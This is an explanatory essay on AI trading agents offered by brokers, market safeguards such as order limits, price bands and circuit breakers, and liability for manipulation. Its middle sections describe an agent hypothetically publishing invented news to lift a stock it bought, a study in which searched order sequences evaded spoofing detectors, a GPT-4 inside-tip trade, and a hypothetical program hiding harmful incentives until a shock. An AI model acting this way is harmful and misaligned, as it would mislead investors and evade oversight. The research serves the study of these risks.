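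An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Seven looked up information such as prices, positions and past orders, and one simulated an order without sending it. Only the other two, which placed and cancelled orders, could affect the market. The agent could buy shares but could not bet on a fall by selling borrowed ones, so it had about as few possible actions as a trading program can have.

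According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can trade in only one of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all of them. An agent that can also send data elsewhere could therefore leak information about accounts in which it cannot trade.

By November 2026, agents could also use the order connection to trade options and cryptocurrency, but not to transfer or lend cryptocurrency, according to the comparison site Finder. Customers can ask an outside agent to show them each order before placing it, but the agent can trade without confirmation if they tell it to. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing its own approval setting for outside agents.

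In September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its app. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that customers review each trade unless they turn approvals off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time and choose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

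Under the employee test terms, a customer who turned approvals off could set up automations that ran as often as once a minute and kept trading until someone paused them. Pausing stopped new orders but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. The public terms may differ. After the September announcement, Robinhood still described its scheduled "Loops" as coming soon.

More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by late September. Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000 accounts, with $1.6 billion of trading in total, or about $8,000 per account. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes these as tool queries, which must be right, because trades would average only about $53 each even if the entire $1.6 billion had changed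 hands on a single day. Most of the queries probably look up prices and positions.

### Other brokers and the letter to the SEC

Several competitors introduced similar products within a few months. KESQ's *Is agentic trading safe?* describes the main differences:

| Product | How it trades | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Public's Agents (March 31) | An agent trades inside Public's own system | The customer approves an agent before it starts |
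| Coinbase for Agents (June 11) | An agent trades cryptocurrency | The customer limits trade size and spending |
| SoFi's Composer (late June) | The software follows rules the customer sets | The customer can test the rules on past data first |

Approving an agent once is a weaker check than approving each trade, because the customer doesn't know which orders will follow. Composer's rules are closer to older trading algorithms because they leave less to a model's judgment. Webull, another broker, lets outside agents trade futures and event contracts, according to Finder. Roberts lists Public among the firms that let customers connect outside agents, but Finder reports that Public keeps the AI in its own app.

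On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these products. KESQ reports that they asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also worried that brokers could avoid their usual duties to investors by calling agents third-party tools, and that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. They asked for an answer by July 31. Finder's later guide mentions the deadline but no reply.

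FINRA, which supervises American brokers, listed AI agents as a risk in its 2026 report. It warned that agents might act without approval, go beyond what the user intended or leak sensitive data, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

Robinhood says customers bear the risk of their agents' trades. The employee test terms also made the tester responsible for any spoofing or other manipulation by the agent, whether or not the tester intended it. A contract like this can determine who pays for a loss, but not whether anyone committed spoofing, which depends on intent.

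### Homemade agents and professional traders

People can also build an agent without a broker's product. In the CNA commentary, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding program to build a trading platform in six days. The platform collects news, web search results and social media posts, has a language model estimate the probability of an event, and trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision.

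The platform sets the size of its bets with the *Kelly criterion*, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. For a contract that costs p dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, the formula is

fraction of money to bet = (q − p) / (1 − p)

where q is the trader's own estimate of the probability. If the contract costs 60 cents and the model estimates 70%, the formula recommends betting a quarter of the account. If the true probability is 60%, the bet has no expected profit and the account has taken a large risk for nothing. An error of ten percentage points, which one misleading article could cause, is enough to do this.

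CNA reports that bots ran 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket. The figure is second-hand and doesn't distinguish language-model agents from simpler programs. It also leaves out the bots that lost money, so it isn't evidence that a typical bot is profitable.

Professional traders are much less convinced that agents will replace them soon. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* on November 20 that they expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it fits the Bank of England's April assessment that agentic AI did not yet pose a systemic risk. Hobbyists can reasonably adopt agents first, because someone with $8,000 in a separate account can tolerate a mistake that would be unacceptable at a large fund. The CNA article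 points out that regulators who survey only banks and other regulated firms will miss these hobbyists.

### A small order connection in an agent with many tools

Robinhood's instructions for connecting an agent cover Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that can run commands on a computer. Users may already have given these agents access to files, email or a browser. Robinhood can restrict what an agent does with the brokerage account, but it says it does not control, supervise or audit outside agents, so its restrictions don't cover what the agent does elsewhere.

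Robinhood also offers agents a credit card, with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase. One example it gives is buying a website domain. An agent that can both trade and use the card could buy shares in a small company, pay for a domain and, if it can also write and upload files, publish a site with invented good news about the company. The broker would see an ordinary share purchase and the card company would see a small payment for a domain, and both amounts could be far below the limits set for the agent.

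This example is hypothetical, and current models may well refuse to do it. The size of the agent's account would limit its profit, but people who believed the site could invest, and lose, much more than the agent invested.

A pure trading algorithm has no way to publish anything, but an agent with many tools can publish harmful messages unless its model refuses or its owner notices in time. The owner may also be the only person who knows which tools the agent has, and can add another in a few minutes without telling the broker.

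## What limits on orders and markets can prevent, and what they cannot

A broker may not know what other tools a customer's agent has, but every order the agent sends has to pass through the broker's systems. Markets have safeguards at that point and at several others, and they differ in what they act on:

| Acts on | Example | Failure it can stop | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single orders | A maximum price or size | Citigroup's largest mistaken orders | Knight's orders, which averaged about 100 shares |
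| A firm's total exposure | A capital threshold | Most of Knight's loss | Spoofing that stays within the threshold |
| Market prices | Price bands and trading halts | Accenture shares selling for one cent | Tacit collusion, which makes prices move less |
| Patterns of behavior | Surveillance of a trader's orders over time | Sarao's spoofing, which he repeated on many days | GPT-4's purchase on an inside tip |
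| The system's objective | Byrd's corrected reward | Much of the spoofing by Byrd's learner | Knight's and Citigroup's accidents, where no program had a goal to correct |

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. These brokers must check every order before sending it, including their customers' orders, and reject any that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or similarity to earlier orders.

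Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $100 million threshold connected to the router would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion of this smaller position as it did of its actual positions, the accident would have cost about $7 million.

The rule was already in force that day, and Knight had broken it. The rule also lets the broker choose the threshold, and the SEC may not learn that a firm has set it badly, or failed to connect it to anything, until after an accident.

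The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it. It must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also have a control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a member of staff switches it back on. This control would have been well suited to Knight's fault. Firms also need a *kill function*, which cancels all their waiting orders at once.

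A kill function doesn't reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight's staff were slow to decide to shut off their router.

All these checks apply to one firm at a time, and many firms can each stay within their limits while selling together. Limits can even cause the selling, as they did in 2022, when funds that invested for British pension schemes had to reduce their borrowing. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, noted that firms with similar stop-loss rules may all sell at once. He still thought that trading programs built on neural networks must have such limits, even though limits that protect a firm can destabilize its market.

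### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges can also restrict the prices at which anyone can trade. In 2013 American exchanges began to introduce *price bands*, which replaced the single-stock halts adopted after the flash crash. For most large companies' shares, nobody can trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the band is 10%, and it is wider for very cheap shares and near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

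A share with an average price of $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42, so an order cannot execute against a placeholder bid of one cent. But the band moves with the price, so a share that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays within about 4% of its recent average and loses 45% of its value in an hour without a pause in trading.

A *circuit breaker* halts the whole American stock market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close:

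| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

These thresholds apply only to falls, so the false tariff headline of April 2025 could not have triggered a market-wide halt when it raised the index by more than 7% within minutes. The hacked tweet of 2013 moved the index by less than 1%, and the traders who seem to have manipulated five-minute Bitcoin bets needed only tiny price movements. A threshold low enough to catch such small movements would stop trading on many ordinary days.

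### Whether halts calm a market or hurry it

The best example of a helpful halt is still the five-second pause just before E-Mini prices recovered in the flash crash. It gave traders time to check their data, but it applied only to futures.

Halts can interfere with each other, as they did on August 24, 2015. American shares fell sharply at the opening after a slump in China. The S&P 500 did not reach the 7% threshold, but the single-stock bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, by SEC staff's count. Many of the 471 were *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. When a fund trades below the value of its basket, arbitrageurs normally buy the fund and sell the basket. That morning, some shares in the baskets had paused or not yet opened, so arbitrageurs could not be sure what a basket was worth or sell all of it. Some funds fell by more than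 20% while the shares they held fell far less.

The pauses broke the link between two prices for the same assets, much as the link between E-Minis and shares had broken in 2010. The pauses did not start the fall, and arbitrage might have been difficult that morning even without them. Exchanges later changed the procedure for reopening paused shares.

Halts may also speed up selling before they begin. A trader who expects the market to close soon has a reason to sell now, and that selling pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. On January 4, 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell 5% that same day, and within minutes of reopening the loss reached 7%. The same thing happened on January 7, and regulators suspended the rule.

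China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left investors little time to sell between them, while the American ones are six points apart. In March 2020 the American market reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13%. This suggests the design matters, but it doesn't prove the halts stopped the falls, because nobody can observe the same day without a halt. The evidence from China has the same problem, since bad news can push prices toward a threshold whether or not traders fear a halt.

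### Lawful orders and unlawful patterns

Suppose a market maker bids for 5,000 shares, sells 500 shares to someone else, and cancels the bid because the index has just dropped. A spoofer can send the same messages. Every order is valid and normal in price and size, and market makers cancel orders all day. American law on spoofing in futures markets depends on whether the trader placed the bid intending to cancel it before anyone accepted it, and a check on orders cannot detect that intent.

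Surveillance programs therefore look for suspicious sequences. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works alongside limits on orders, using a simulated order book with two kinds of control. A *gate* can reject an order before it reaches the market, and a *detector* checks the record afterward and raises an alert. A gate that rejects a single order for 60 units may accept six orders for 10 units each, so one version also capped the total a trader could have waiting on each side of the book.

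In the first tests, two language models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 sessions, either buying a fixed amount at a low price or acting as a market maker. No session produced a spoofing alert. The only alerts were for *self-matches*, in which a trader's new order executes against its own waiting order. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without a gate, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

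The gates reduced self-matches to zero because they reject any order that would cause one, so this result does not show that the models submitted fewer such orders. The gate with the total cap also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly through rules other than the cap.

A gate can also prevent a detector from flagging larger patterns. If the gate caps a trader's waiting orders at 20 units and the detector's alert for combined orders starts at 30, the alert can never go off. A firm that reports no alerts under these settings has shown that its gate works, but has learned nothing about its detector or its agent.

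Nandi and colleagues then used a search program to look for sequences of orders that would benefit from misleading the simulated market without breaking the detector's rules. It found them for most of the market conditions they tried. They ran the 24 selected sequences 100 times each and compared three detectors, using a legitimate market maker with large orders to measure false alarms:

| Detector | Alerts on the searched sequences | False alerts on the large market maker |
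|---|---|---|
| Written conduct rules | 0 of 2,400 sessions | 0 of 100 |
| Ratio of order messages to trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 |

The learned detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Nandi and colleagues trained it on sequences of the same general type as those it was tested on. It also relied heavily on all the searched sequences using market orders, while the legitimate traders waited for others to trade with them.

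The written rules' score of zero is probably too pessimistic, because the simulated prices were calm. When the researchers took sequences found without a gate and replayed them on real price movements, the rules raised alerts in more than half of the sessions. A new search on those prices reduced that share to about a tenth, though in some cases most or all of the gain disappeared. The sequences also lost money overall, since misleading the market recovered only part of their trading costs.

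Capping the total at twice the usual depth at the best prices cut the best gain the searches found by roughly 40%, but by much less when only orders close to the best price could move the market. Capping it at the usual depth cut the gain by about 60% or more, but also shut out the two larger legitimate market makers almost completely. These comparisons are rough because they use the best results from different searches.

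Sonnet also refused to design such sequences in all 240 rounds in which the researchers asked it to. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one prompt, and a simple search program found the sequences without a language model.

### Liability for a strategy nobody chose

Prosecutors could point to the design of Sarao's program, which kept moving his sell orders so that nobody would fill them. If a program is rewarded for profit and learns to spoof, its developers may have written nothing about spoofing and may not know that it happens. *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), by a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues that the law on manipulation has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption.

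In 2021, the legal scholars Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued that rules based on human intent are poorly suited to learning systems whose decisions even their developers may be unable to explain. Under such rules, a firm might escape liability because nobody there understood its program, which would reward firms for not investigating how their programs work.

One alternative is to judge orders by their effect. European law already partly does this. Regulators can impose civil penalties for orders that give misleading signals about supply or demand without having to prove that the trader planned to mislead, although criminal cases generally do require intent. But effects alone do not separate manipulators from honest traders. In the *TradeGauntlet* simulations, a patient market maker doing its normal job gained more from the market's reaction to its orders than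 the searched sequences did in the same conditions, so a rule against such gains would have penalized the market maker first.

Another proposal is *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for the harm its program causes, however careful it was. The firm can best test its own program, and under this rule it no longer benefits from not knowing what the program might do. However, it is still difficult to prove that the program caused the harm when normal volatility is far larger than the effect of a few orders. A firm also cannot pay more than it has, so poorly funded firms might take the risk while careful ones give up useful programs.

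Hall would hold managers responsible if they chose a complicated model when a simple one was available and the difference between the two caused the trouble. A court would then judge whether a person made a reasonable choice, and would not have to decide what a neural network intended. This standard would work less well for hobbyists who connect agents to their own brokerage accounts, since they have no manager and probably could not test a model.

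### What central banks propose

In the same 2024 speech, Hall imagined a program that makes money by predicting other traders' orders. It might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable, behave normally until a shock arrives, and then make the shock worse. He suggested training such programs to follow regulators' rule books and testing them in simulated markets, with scenarios designed to reveal hidden incentives like this. The tests would have to continue after the program went into use, because further training can erase what it learned. They would also have to distinguish a program that follows the rules from one that has only learned to avoid detection, which no existing test can do reliably. Hall said a more cautious option, which he understood to be current practice, is to use neural networks to find trading ideas and simpler programs to carry them out.

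Hall stressed that he was describing future programs, not anything he saw in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same danger that month, including what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

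Firms have been quicker to adopt AI than to let it trade alone. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarizes a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, and 80% of the 105 that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. The survey covers all of finance, but only the firms that replied. On trading in particular, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

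Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. She asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also raised the possibility of building public goals into agents' objectives. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank cited its testing when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

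Existing circuit breakers halt trading for everyone when prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. A stop aimed at AI could act earlier and let other traders continue, but exchanges would need to know which orders come from which models, which they generally don't now. It could also remove buyers while prices are falling. If AI agents had become the main market makers, switching them all off would empty the order book, much as the withdrawal of market makers did in May 2010.
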